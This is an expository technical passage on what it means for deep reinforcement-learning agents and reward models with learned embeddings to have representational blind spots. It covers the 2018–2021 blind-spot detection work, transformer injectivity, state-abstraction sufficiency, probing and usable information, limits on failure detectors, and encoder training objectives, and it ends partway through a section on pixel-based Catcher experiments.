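# Finding what deep reinforcement-learning agents and reward models fail to distinguish when their states are learned embeddings

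## How blind spots were first defined, and what the method needs from hand-written features

An artificial agent has a representational blind spot when it treats a set of situations alike although no single action is acceptable in all of them. Its internal description of the situation either leaves out something relevant to what it should do, or includes it but the agent's choice doesn't depend on it. The first methods for finding such blind spots date from 2018 and dealt with agents whose description of the world was a short list of numbers chosen by a person. Agents that work from images or text learn their own description, a long vector whose coordinates have no names, and it is much less clear what should count as a blind spot in these agents or how to find one. The same difficulty arises with reward models, which are networks that learn from human judgements to score behaviour and whose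 scores developers use to train other agents.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The difference between the values of two actions in the same state is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worse one. Trial and error with a real car would be slow and dangerous, so engineers often train the agent in a simulator, a software imitation of the task, and then use the learned policy in the real world.

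In deep RL the policy is a neural network, which Echchahed and Castro's *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into an encoder and a policy head. The encoder turns a raw observation, such as a camera image, into a vector of real numbers called the embedding, and the policy head turns the embedding into an action. The policy head receives nothing else, so if the encoder drops a difference between two situations, that difference cannot affect what the agent does. Designers often train the two parts together on the reward alone, and sometimes train the encoder beforehand on a separate task; *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) describes both approaches. Either way, nobody decides what each coordinate of the embedding stands for.

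### The ambulance and the large white car

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a driving example. A car learns to steer, turn and stop in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, an ambulance comes up beside it. The car represents the ambulance the same way as any other large white vehicle, so it drives on when it should pull over. RL researchers call it state aliasing when two different states have the same representation. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the two states require different actions and the agent cannot tell them apart. Correcting the policy doesn't help either, because a car that learned to stop for this observation would also stop for every other large white vehicle.

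The proposed remedy is a map of where the agent is likely to go wrong, so that it can ask for help there. Building the map requires an overseer, which the paper calls an "oracle", that has access to the true state and judges the agent's actions. The overseer may be a person or a machine with better or different sensors. For example, a laser scanner detects shape but not colour, while a camera detects colour but not shape.

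The definition appears in the 2018 paper and again, with small changes of notation, in the longer study by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*. Let O(s) be the observation that the agent gets when the true state is s, and let π be the policy it learned in the simulator. Let A(s, a) be 0 if the overseer accepts action a in state s, and 1 if not. An observation o is a blind spot when

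there is a real state s such that O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

An observation is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that maps to it, however rarely that state occurs. One justified rejection is therefore enough to prove a blind spot, but even a thousand approvals do not rule one out, because the next large white vehicle may be an ambulance.

The definition depends on the overseer's tolerance as well as on the agent. In the experiments, an action counts as acceptable if its value falls short of the best action's value by less than some margin, so a wider margin leaves fewer blind spots. The definition also doesn't specify why the action must be wrong, so an agent that recognizes a bend in the road but takes it too fast satisfies the condition too. The 2018 paper largely excluded such cases by assuming that the policy was optimal in the simulator,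 so that the remaining errors came from the representation. The 2020 paper dropped that assumption, and an agent with a half-trained policy then marked more observations as blind spots.

### Catcher

The main test bed is Catcher, a small video game in which a fruit falls straight down from a random position and the player slides a paddle left or right to catch it. The agent's state is three numbers: the horizontal positions of the paddle and the fruit, and the fruit's height. In the simulator, the reward is W − |paddle x − fruit x|, where W is the width of the screen, so the agent learns to get under the fruit.

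The "real world" is a second version of the game. Nothing changes on the left half of the screen, but some fruits on the right half are bad. The reward for a bad fruit is the distance |paddle x − fruit x|, with a penalty of 100 when the paddle is directly underneath. The agent's three numbers don't include the fruit's type.

If the screen is ten columns wide and the agent observes [6, 8, 5], the paddle is two columns to the left of the fruit, and the policy moves it right. This is the best move if the fruit is good. If the fruit is bad, moving right halves the reward and brings the paddle one step from the penalty, so an agent that knew the type would move left. This agent moves right in both cases, so a strict overseer, who accepts only the best action, treats [6, 8, 5] as a blind spot. The observation [1, 3, 5] is the same arrangement in the left half of the screen. Only good fruits fall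 there, so moving right is correct and the observation is safe.

The other game is a variant of Flappy Bird, in which the agent steers a bird between pipes. The state is five numbers: the heights of the upper pipe, the lower pipe and the bird, the bird's speed, and its distance from the pipe. The agent cannot observe whether a pipe is steel or copper. The simulator rewards flying high on the approach, but the altered game gives a penalty of 100 for flying high near copper pipes.

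The map for either game is built from the overseer's labels, which come from corrections, demonstrations or, as a baseline, randomly sampled states. With corrections, the overseer watches the agent play and steps in when an action is unacceptable. With demonstrations, the overseer plays, and the agent records an "action mismatch" as a sign of a possible problem each time it would have acted differently. The labels are noisy because two different actions may both be acceptable and because one observation collects labels from several real states. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, a statistical method popular in crowdsourcing, reduces this noise by estimating the true labels and the error rates together. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then learns to predict blind spots from the features.

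The scores below are for Catcher, on observations missing from the labelled data. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged observations that are blind spots) with recall (the share of blind spots that the classifier flags), and a perfect score is 1. The lenient overseer rejects only the most serious mistakes.

| Source of labels | F1, strict overseer | F1, lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, action mismatches | 0.993 | 0.833 |
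| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, action mismatches | 0.477 | 0.274 |

The first and last rows use the same kind of label and differ only in which states are labeled. With a lenient overseer, that difference alone takes the score from 0.833 to 0.274. A skilled player avoids bad fruits, so the demonstrations hardly ever enter the region where the agent's mistakes are dangerous. Corrections come closer to it because the agent is the one playing. Random sampling covers everything, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that nobody would give feedback on states drawn at random. The good scores therefore come from the unrealistic condition, in a game with three features and a program as the overseer.

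The map can still be useful. In Flappy Bird, one agent asked for help wherever a map built from a lenient overseer's corrections predicted a blind spot. It asked 14% of the time and scored −125, compared with −316 for an agent that never asked and about 13 for one that always did.

### What the list of features does

Much of the method depends on its hand-written features, three numbers in Catcher and five in Flappy Bird, which it uses for several separate purposes.

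Hand-written features allow labels to be pooled because the same short list of numbers recurs often. The input to the cleaning step is a table with one row per observation, and each row contains all the verdicts the overseer has given on that observation. *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* (Matheson, 2019), a news article on the research, explains why the verdicts are kept together. A car has driven past large vehicles many times without a complaint, but once the vehicle was an ambulance. If nine out of ten verdicts are "acceptable", a majority vote labels the situation safe. A method that uses all ten verdicts can detect the mixture and still report a blind spot.

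An agent that plays from pixels has no such rows. Two frames of the same white car, taken a moment apart, differ in thousands of pixels, and the encoder will almost always turn them into vectors that differ at least slightly. Each vector then has only one label, so it can't have the contradictory labels that indicate aliasing in Catcher. Where no two inputs share an embedding, the definition of a blind spot covers only ordinary mistakes.

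The features also let the classifier judge observations that no overseer has labelled. This relies on the assumption that blind spots do not occur at random and that they correlate with features the agent has. For example, an agent that cannot recognise an ambulance may still register its size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and white. In Catcher the assumption holds by design, because bad fruits fall only on the right. A decision tree can therefore separate most blind spots from other states by splitting on "fruit x greater than 5" and on the distance between paddle and fruit. A few labels from one part of the right half help it classify the rest of that half.

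Whether an embedding supports this kind of inference depends on what the encoder kept and which inputs it placed near one another. The aims of the two fields conflict here. Echchahed and Castro describe a good encoder as one that discards details irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of buildings in driving. In a simulator without ambulances, the colour of a vehicle is just as irrelevant, so a good encoder by this standard would drop it, and the blind-spot classifier would lose the clue it needs. A feature on a hand-written list stays there whether or not the reward ever depended on it.

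Nearness in the embedding is a problem for the same reason. According to the survey, points close together in the embedding should have similar values, even if their inputs look different. But these are values under the reward used to train the encoder, and nothing in that training groups the situations that will turn out to be dangerous in the real world into one region, where a few labels could mark them all. This argument is based on what encoders are meant to do. Real encoders may keep far more information than their task requires, and how much they keep has to be measured.

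The 2020 study also uses the hand-written features to predict transitions. When feedback comes as corrections, the overseer always steers the agent away before it reaches the worst states, so those states are never labeled. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill the gap by estimating which observation follows which after each action, then passing every "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the likely path. In Catcher, this brought the reward to about the level of an agent that had gathered its data unsafely, without an overseer to stop it. The transition model is easy to estimate with three coordinates, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect difficulty in high-dimensional spaces.

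Last, the feature list lets the experimenters name what the agent is missing. They can say "fruit type" because the true state is the agent's state plus an entry that the agent lacks. Later work by members of the same group relies on this even more. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) used demonstrations to identify features that the human relies on and the agent misses. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) represented a blind spot as a mask over the feature list, a string of zeros and ones in which a 1 marks a feature that the actor cannot observe. From the actor's behaviour and a record of its errors, the method infers the mask and, separately, how often the actor slips, which provides the test of cause that the 2018 definition lacks.

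Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. The state was [horizontal distance, vertical distance, colour], and after 100 data points the method assigned 70% probability to the correct mask, (0, 0, 1). In a second experiment, people cooked from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. The method recovered the exact mask about 30% of the time, against 0.2% for a random guess, although most of the participants' errors were lapses. Both results are respectable, but they depend on an overseer who already has the complete list of features and knows the optimal policy. An embedding has no such list to mask. Setting coordinate 212 to zero does not correspond to being unable to see colour, or to anything else a person could name. For images, Ramakrishnan and colleagues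 suggest a blind spot that changes with the state, such as a region of the picture that the actor cannot see, but they leave this as a possible extension.

### The proposal for learned states

The formal part of the 2020 study allows for a state space that is "manually designed or learned", and the introduction gives deep RL as a reason to look for blind spots, since nobody can specify in advance a representation that the agent learns for itself. The experiments, however, use only the two hand-written lists. The 2021 study uses named features again, and the abstract of Ramakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes all three of its parts in terms of limited observation or of features that an agent or a human attends to or ignores.

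Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a way to handle high-dimensional states as future work, but they did not test it. They note that with continuous states, many real states will no longer map to a single observation. They would therefore cluster similar states or learn "domain-agnostic" features, which capture the essentials of the task regardless of how it looks. Labels for similar states could then go into one row and through the same cleaning step as before, and a larger model, perhaps a deep network, would replace the random forest. They also suggest estimating the transition model in the smaller space of clusters or learned features.

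The plan is reasonable as engineering, but it changes what contradictory labels mean. In Catcher, opposite labels on [6, 8, 5] prove aliasing because the agent received the same three numbers both times. Opposite labels within a cluster do not prove it, because the clustering may have grouped states whose embeddings are far enough apart for the policy head to act differently on each. The supposed blind spot would then be an artifact of the clustering. If the clusters are small enough to rule this out, most will again hold only one label. Domain-agnostic features add another risk. Appearance is a large part of what distinguishes an ambulance from a white van, so features built to ignore appearance may merge the two even where the agent does not. The method therefore depends on a similarity measure that matches the distinctions the agent can make, and the 2020 proposal does not specify how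 to choose one.

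## What can count as a blind spot in a learned embedding

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' definition of a blind spot has two faults. It counts ordinary policy errors, such as taking a bend too fast, as blind spots. It also counts only these errors when no two inputs share an embedding.

The first fault is easy to repair. Let B be a set of states with the same representation, and let A(s, a) = 1 again mean that the overseer rejects action a in state s. Then B is a blind spot when

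for every action a there is a state s in B with A(s, a) = 1.

Any action the agent takes in response to this representation is unacceptable somewhere in B. The bend no longer qualifies, since braking is acceptable throughout. The ambulance qualifies only if the overseer would object to the car pulling over for every large white van. If the overseer would tolerate that, pulling over is an acceptable action, and the car's failure to do it is a policy error.

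The condition has to cover whole sets of states because checking only pairs can miss a blind spot. Suppose the overseer accepts actions 1 and 2 in one state, 2 and 3 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third. Each pair of states has an acceptable action in common, but no action is acceptable in all three.

The second fault is harder to define. When the state is three numbers in a video game, it is clear what "the same representation" means. For a learned embedding, it could mean that two vectors are equal, that they are close, that no simple model can distinguish them, or that the agent acts the same on both. Which inputs form a blind spot depends on which definition is used.

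### Whether language models merge inputs

A transformer, the network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token, layer by layer. In a decoder-only transformer, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector draws on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from this last vector, so the vector serves as the embedding when a language model acts as an agent.

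Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer's map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective with probability one, meaning that all distinct prompts up to the maximum length have distinct vectors. The proof assumes that the weights start at random and that gradient descent then runs for any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The result holds even though several parts of a transformer lose information when taken alone. Layer normalisation, for example, shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, so two vectors that differ only in length come out almost the same.

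The proof fixes two prompts s and s′ and looks at the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

It assumes that every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that near each point the function equals a convergent power series. Then h is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. If the prompts first differ at position i, for instance, one attention head can copy information about token i into the last vector. Random initialisation from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of choosing weights where h is zero. Gradient descent doesn't lead to such weights either, because each step is an analytic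 map that can stretch or bend a region of weights but almost never collapses it to zero volume. There are only finitely many prompts, so the sets of weights that fail to separate some pair still have no volume when combined.

A network with a single unit, which multiplies its input by a weight w and applies an activation function, shows why the choice of activation function matters. With GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, the inputs 1 and 2 give equal outputs only at w = 0 and at one point near w = −0.52. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they give equal outputs for every negative w, which is half of all possible weights. A wide ReLU layer will seldom merge two inputs completely, since every unit would have to give both the same output, but the probability is no longer zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

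All 18 language models in a survey by Nikolaou and colleagues use analytic activations. But many image encoders in deep RL use ReLU, and extending the result to vision transformers is still an open problem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, but it also formally excludes ReLU, along with gradient clipping and low-precision training. Clipping and low precision are common, so even for language models the theorem describes an idealised training run.

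Computers also store rounded numbers, so whether collisions occur in practice has to be tested. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors in tests on six models. No pair was within one millionth of each other, the distance they counted as a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. Again they found no collisions. The close pairs they inspected in two larger models were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

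Rounding the embedding itself can produce collisions. When von Strauss rounded the internal vectors of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 8 bits per number, none of the sampled prompts collided, but at 4 bits a few did, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their low-precision tests, but they rounded the weights, not the vectors. The theorem therefore does not rule out collisions in an agent that stores or passes on coarsely rounded embeddings.

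For a full-precision language model, exact merging is very unlikely to explain why an agent ignores a difference. The last vector almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but the policy head may not be able to use that information. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, but their algorithm needed the vectors at every position and had to run the model on each candidate token it tried, which took an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. A policy head performs no such search, and the problem of efficiently recovering a prompt from the last vector alone remains unsolved.

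### Equal embeddings and sufficient representations

The strictest reading of "treats alike" is that two states have equal embeddings. RL theory has studied this case for a long time under the name of state abstraction. Let φ be the encoder, π\* the optimal policy and Q\* the action values under that policy. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define two standards for a sufficient representation:

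- φ is π\*-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂).
- φ is Q\*-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a.

If a driving agent's embedding omits the colour of the traffic light, it is neither Q\*-sufficient nor π\*-sufficient. Q\*-sufficiency implies π\*-sufficiency because the optimal action is the one with the highest value. The converse is false because two states can share an optimal action but differ in value.

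The difference between the two standards matters during learning. Suppose an agent driving a car reaches a fork. The left road gives a reward of −1 and leads to a junction worth 10, while the right road gives a reward of 0 and leads to a junction worth 0. Driving straight on is best at both junctions, so a π\*-sufficient encoder may merge them. Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience, then keeps a single value V for the merged junction. Turning left appears to be worth V − 1 and turning right V, so the agent turns right and gets 0 instead of 9. It makes this mistake at the fork, which it represents correctly, because the encoder merged two junctions where it still acts optimally. A search for blind spots that looked only for wrong actions would therefore flag the fork and miss the merged junctions.

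*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought these and other kinds of merging into one scheme. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an RL task. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the main results. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy when states are merged by the Q\* standard, but it can settle on a worse one when they are merged by the π\* standard. Methods that adjust the policy directly, without estimating values, may still work on states merged by the π\* standard.

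The strictest kind of merging in the 2006 scheme joins states only if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample to the original theorem that such states have equal action values under any policy. A policy that reacts to an irrelevant background may choose different actions in two equivalent successor states, and the values then differ. A guarantee about merged states therefore assumes that the policy ignores whatever the merging removed.

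Sufficiency also depends on the reward, so Rakelly and colleagues define it relative to a set of reward functions. The three numbers in Catcher are sufficient for the simulator's reward but not for the altered game. A representation can therefore be fully sufficient in training and still have a blind spot afterwards.

Finally, an insufficient representation may be good enough for the overseer. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study encoders that merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most a small amount ε. Let a be the best action in s₁. For any state s₂ merged with it and any other action b,

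Q\*(s₂, a) ≥ Q\*(s₁, a) − ε ≥ Q\*(s₁, b) − ε ≥ Q\*(s₂, b) − 2ε.

So action a is at most 2ε worse than the best action in s₂. If the overseer accepts any action within some margin of the best, and that margin is larger than 2ε, then a is acceptable in every merged state and there is no blind spot.

Defining a blind spot as different states sharing the same embedding does not work in general, because an injective encoder would then have no blind spots. An encoder that encrypted its input would be both π\*-sufficient and Q\*-sufficient, but the policy head could not use its output.

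### Nearby embeddings

A looser definition counts x and x′ as alike when their embeddings are close but not necessarily equal, meaning ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ < δ for some threshold δ. Two such inputs form a blind pair if they differ in a way people care about. This definition is attractive for large searches because the distance is easy to compute and requires no further training.

A suitable δ is hard to choose because it depends on the embedding's scale. If a developer multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the first weights of the policy head by 100, the agent would behave the same. But every distance would be 100 times larger, so many pairs would no longer count as blind under the same δ. Real models also differ in scale. The smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the final layer was 0.620 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini-instruct. Within Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest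 distance rose from 0.005 in the first layer to 3.975 in the last. Von Strauss attributes such growth mainly to the vectors getting longer with depth, and finds that the distances stay roughly stable across layers after rescaling by a typical length.

Rescaling doesn't solve the whole problem, because a difference can be large and still have no effect on the output. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia in front of the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Llama-3.1-8B predicted "dog" as the next token every time, yet its final vectors were all at least 6.227 apart, ten times the smallest distance between ordinary prompts in the same model. A difference's effect on the action depends on its direction, but a plain distance gives every direction the same weight.

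Closeness also does not divide inputs into separate groups. If x is within δ of x′ and x′ is within δ of x″, x and x″ may be almost 2δ apart. A long enough chain of such steps can connect an ambulance to a bicycle, so there is no natural set B to which the overseer's condition could apply.

### What a probe can read

One can also judge an embedding by what another model can extract from it. A probe is a small model trained to predict a named quantity, such as "ambulance or not", from a fixed embedding. By this standard, two kinds of input count as alike if no probe of a chosen class can tell them apart.

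Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Let Z be the embedding, Y the quantity of interest and 𝒱 the class of permitted probes. Each probe f turns an embedding z into probabilities for the possible values of Y. The uncertainty that remains when the best permitted probe reads the embedding is

H_𝒱(Y | Z) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[z](y) over all f in 𝒱.

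The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best guess made without the embedding:

I_𝒱(Z → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | Z).

The unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between total and usable information with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. The same can happen inside an embedding. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the vehicle is an ambulance exactly when their signs differ. If the four sign combinations are equally common, half the vehicles are ambulances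 and the uncertainty is 1 bit. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted coordinates, removes none of that uncertainty, while a probe that can multiply the two coordinates removes all of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high total information but low usable information when it encodes a quantity in a very nonlinear way.

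Usable information isn't sensitive to scale as distance is, because a linear probe can shrink its weights when the embedding grows. Under Shannon's measure, no processing can add information about Y. An encoder can still help because usable information can increase from one layer to the next, as it does when someone decrypts a message, so whether a probe finds a blind spot may depend on which layer it reads.

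This reading's weakness is that it depends on 𝒱. A larger class leaves the remaining uncertainty the same or lower, so a small network may recover a distinction that linear probes miss. However, a very large class tends to overfit when labels are scarce. The sensible choice is the class of policy heads that the developer would be willing to train, because a negative result then means that a new head would not help. A difference that no probe in this class can recover counts as lost for that agent, even if a search like the one on GPT-2 could in principle find it.

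Averages can also hide a blind spot, because dangerous cases are rare. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the total uncertainty about the label is only 0.011 bits, so an encoder that removed the distinction completely would lose at most that much. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which measures how much the input helps in a single case and is negative when the model would do better to ignore the input. Balancing the test data, with as many ambulances as vans, also makes the loss visible. With either method, someone has to name the distinction before they can probe for it.

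### What the agent does

Under the last reading, which ignores the agent's internals, a set of inputs is a blind spot if the agent takes the same action on all of them even though no single action is acceptable for all of them. This reading is the closest to what the overseer cares about, and it applies even when nobody can inspect the agent's embeddings.

Without a restriction, however, the revised definition again covers ordinary mistakes, which was the first fault of the original. Suppose a car can only drive on or pull over, and it wrongly drives on past a stop sign that it has detected. We can pair this state with any stretch of open motorway where driving on is right and pulling over is unacceptable. The car drives on in both places, and neither action is acceptable in both, so the pair satisfies the definition. Nearly every error can be paired with another state in this way.

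A test for a blind spot should compare inputs that differ only in the respect under investigation, such as the same street scene with a white van or an ambulance. If the two inputs require different actions but the agent takes the same one, its choice doesn't depend on that difference in that scene. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, "the same" needs a tolerance, which should reflect how much the action would have to change to become acceptable. The test doesn't show whether the embedding lacks the difference or the policy head doesn't use it.

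### One pair under four definitions

Suppose the embeddings of a van and an ambulance differ by 0.1 along one axis and are otherwise identical. The policy head scores driving on and pulling over, and the car takes the action with the higher score. For the van, driving on wins by a margin of 2. This axis has a weight of 5 in the margin, so the ambulance's margin differs from the van's by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Even if the difference favours pulling over, driving on still wins by 1.5, and the car drives past the ambulance. The action would change only if the embeddings were more than 0.4 apart or the weight were more than 20.

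A probe may separate the same pair easily. Suppose other vans and ambulances scatter around these two positions with a standard deviation of 0.02. A probe that draws a line halfway between the positions then misclassifies about 0.6% of cases. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and the same distance of 0.1, it would misclassify about 40%, so whether a probe can read the difference depends on the spread as well as the distance.

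The table applies each definition to the pair, with the smaller scatter and an overseer who accepts neither action in both cases.

| Inputs count as alike if | Is this pair a blind spot? | Where the definition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Their embeddings are equal | No | An injective encoder never has a blind spot |
| Their embeddings are closer than δ | Yes if δ = 0.2, no if δ = 0.05 | Rescaling the embedding changes the answer |
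| No permitted probe separates them | No | The policy head may ignore what the probe reads |
| The agent takes the same action | Yes | Ordinary errors also count, unless the inputs are matched |

The car behaves dangerously here, so a definition under which it has no blind spot is missing something. The two negative answers are still useful because they show that the encoder has kept the difference. The most workable approach is to establish the blind spot by comparing the agent's actions on matched inputs, and then use the embedding to find its cause.

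### Sensor, encoder and policy head

A distinction can fail at the sensor, in the encoder or in the policy head, and the repair is different in each case.

If two situations produce identical sensor readings, as happens in Catcher, the agent cannot tell them apart. More training won't help. The agent needs another sensor, or help from an overseer who has one.

If the readings differ but the embedding doesn't preserve the difference in a usable form, the encoder loses the distinction. Training a new policy head on the same embedding won't help, because the head would still receive indistinguishable inputs. The developer has to retrain the encoder on data in which the difference matters, or give the policy head a second input that bypasses the encoder.

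A distinction is unused if a probe can detect it in the embedding but the action doesn't change with it, as with the van and the ambulance in the worked example. Retraining only the policy head, and not the encoder, is enough to fix this if the training examples require different actions for the two inputs.

A developer can locate the failure by working through the agent in the same order. A strong classifier trained on the raw readings shows whether the sensor records the difference. Probes on the embedding show whether the encoder has kept it, and comparing the agent's actions on matched inputs shows whether the policy head uses it. Success at either of the first two steps proves that the information is present at that stage. Failure is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a better classifier or more labelled examples might have succeeded. In a network with many layers, the boundary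 between encoder and policy head is partly a matter of convention, and moving it by a few layers can change whether a distinction counts as lost by the encoder or unused by the policy head.

### The limit on detectors

Developers often add a detector to a finished agent: a second model that reads the embedding and warns when the agent may be about to fail. Let g be any such detector, so that its warning for input x is D(x) = g(φ(x)). If two inputs have equal embeddings, then

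D(x) = g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) = D(x′).

The proof assumes nothing about g, so it covers both failure predictors, which learn from labelled outcomes, and novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. It holds however many labels the detector was trained on. A detector without randomness must either flag both inputs as risky or pass both, and one with randomness gives both the same probability of a warning.

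Flagging everything in a merged group is sometimes a good solution. If the group contains one ambulance for every 999 vans, the best possible risk estimate is 0.001 for each vehicle. A detector that flags the whole group catches every ambulance but also raises 999 false alarms for each one. That may be tolerable if the car only has to slow down, but not if it has to stop and call a human each time.

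A weaker limit applies when two embeddings are close but not equal. If the detector's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, two inputs whose embeddings are d apart have scores that differ by at most L × d. With L = 5 and d = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.5, the same as for the policy head in the worked example. A more sensitive detector could separate the pair, provided that ordinary variation between vehicles doesn't hide the difference.

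Where the failure occurs therefore determines what a detector can achieve. If the embedding contains the distinction but the policy head has not learned to use it, the detector still can. If the encoder discarded the distinction, the detector must read something other than the embedding, such as the raw input or an earlier layer. If the sensor never recorded the difference, the states produce the same reading, and the detector needs information from outside the agent to tell them apart.

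## Experiments in which the missing distinction is known

Methods for finding blind spots are hard to test on an ordinary agent because nobody has a full list of what the agent misses. Some experimenters therefore remove a distinction themselves, or choose a training method that in theory may discard one. They can then compare the known answer with what the encoder keeps, how the agent behaves or what a detection method finds.

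### Three objectives for training an encoder

Rakelly and colleagues studied encoders that designers train before there is any reward to learn from. The training data are a record of states and actions, and the encoder learns by maximizing the mutual information I, in bits, between parts of that record. Let Zₜ be the embedding at step t and Aₜ the action taken there. The three objectives are:

- Forward information, J_fwd = I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ). The embedding and the action together should predict the next embedding.
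- State-only information, J_state = I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ). The embedding alone should predict the embedding k steps later.
- Inverse information, J_inv = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ). Two embeddings should reveal the action taken at the first of them.

Rakelly and colleagues study three objectives for training encoders, all close to methods in common use. They call an objective sufficient if every encoder that maximizes it preserves the optimal action values, and they prove that only forward information is sufficient.

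Their counterexample for the state-only objective has four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions, which we can call left and right. The agent moves from s₀ or s₃ to s₁ or s₂, then back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward. Say that the agent reaches s₂ by going left from s₀ or right from s₃. In the training data, the agent chooses left and right equally often, so it spends a quarter of its time in each state.

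If the encoder keeps all four states apart, the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing the current state reduces it to 1 bit, so J_state is 1 bit. Now suppose the encoder merges s₀ and s₃. The agent spends half its time in the merged state and a quarter in each of the others, which makes 1.5 bits of uncertainty. From the merged state the next one is still a coin toss, but from s₁ or s₂ it is always the merged state, so on average 0.5 bits remain. The objective is again 1 bit, and training has no reason to keep the two states apart. The forward objective does penalize the merger:

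| Objective, in bits | Four separate states | s₀ and s₃ merged |
|---|---|---|
| State-only | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| Forward | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |

Rakelly and colleagues then used value iteration, a standard planning method, to compute a policy on the merged states. Its return was 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the original states. In the merged state, left and right each appear to reach the reward half the time, so their computed values are equal. An agent could still do well if it always went from s₂ to s₀, because turning left would then always be correct. But both exits from s₂ lead to the same merged state and have the same computed value, so only chance would select that policy. For an overseer who accepts only the best action, the merged state is a blind spot whether or not the agent follows that policy.

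The inverse objective fails because it can discard whatever the agent does not control. Rakelly and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a traffic light. An encoder can merge red and green but keep the car's position, which is enough to infer perfectly whether the car stopped or went on. The return with this encoder is again half the optimum. Also requiring the embedding to predict the immediate reward doesn't help, because the reward is the same in both states until the car acts.

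The guarantee for forward information covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Suppose a lamp changes colour at random at every step, and its colour determines which of two buttons gives a reward. The colour doesn't help predict the next state, so a forward encoder may drop it even though the agent needs it. The proof also assumes that the training data reach every state, which isn't true of data from a simulator without ambulances.

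### Catcher from pixels

To see whether these losses occur in practice, Rakelly and colleagues used Catcher again, this time giving the agent images of 64 by 64 pixels. They collected 50,000 transitions by moving the paddle at random and trained a convolutional encoder on them with each objective. They then froze the encoder and trained an RL agent on its 256-dimensional embeddings. They also trained a separate decoder to recover the true positions of the objects from the same embeddings.

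The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so an inverse encoder can omit the fruit. The decoder recovered the fruit's position poorly from this encoder, and the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower return with the inverse encoder than with the forward encoder.

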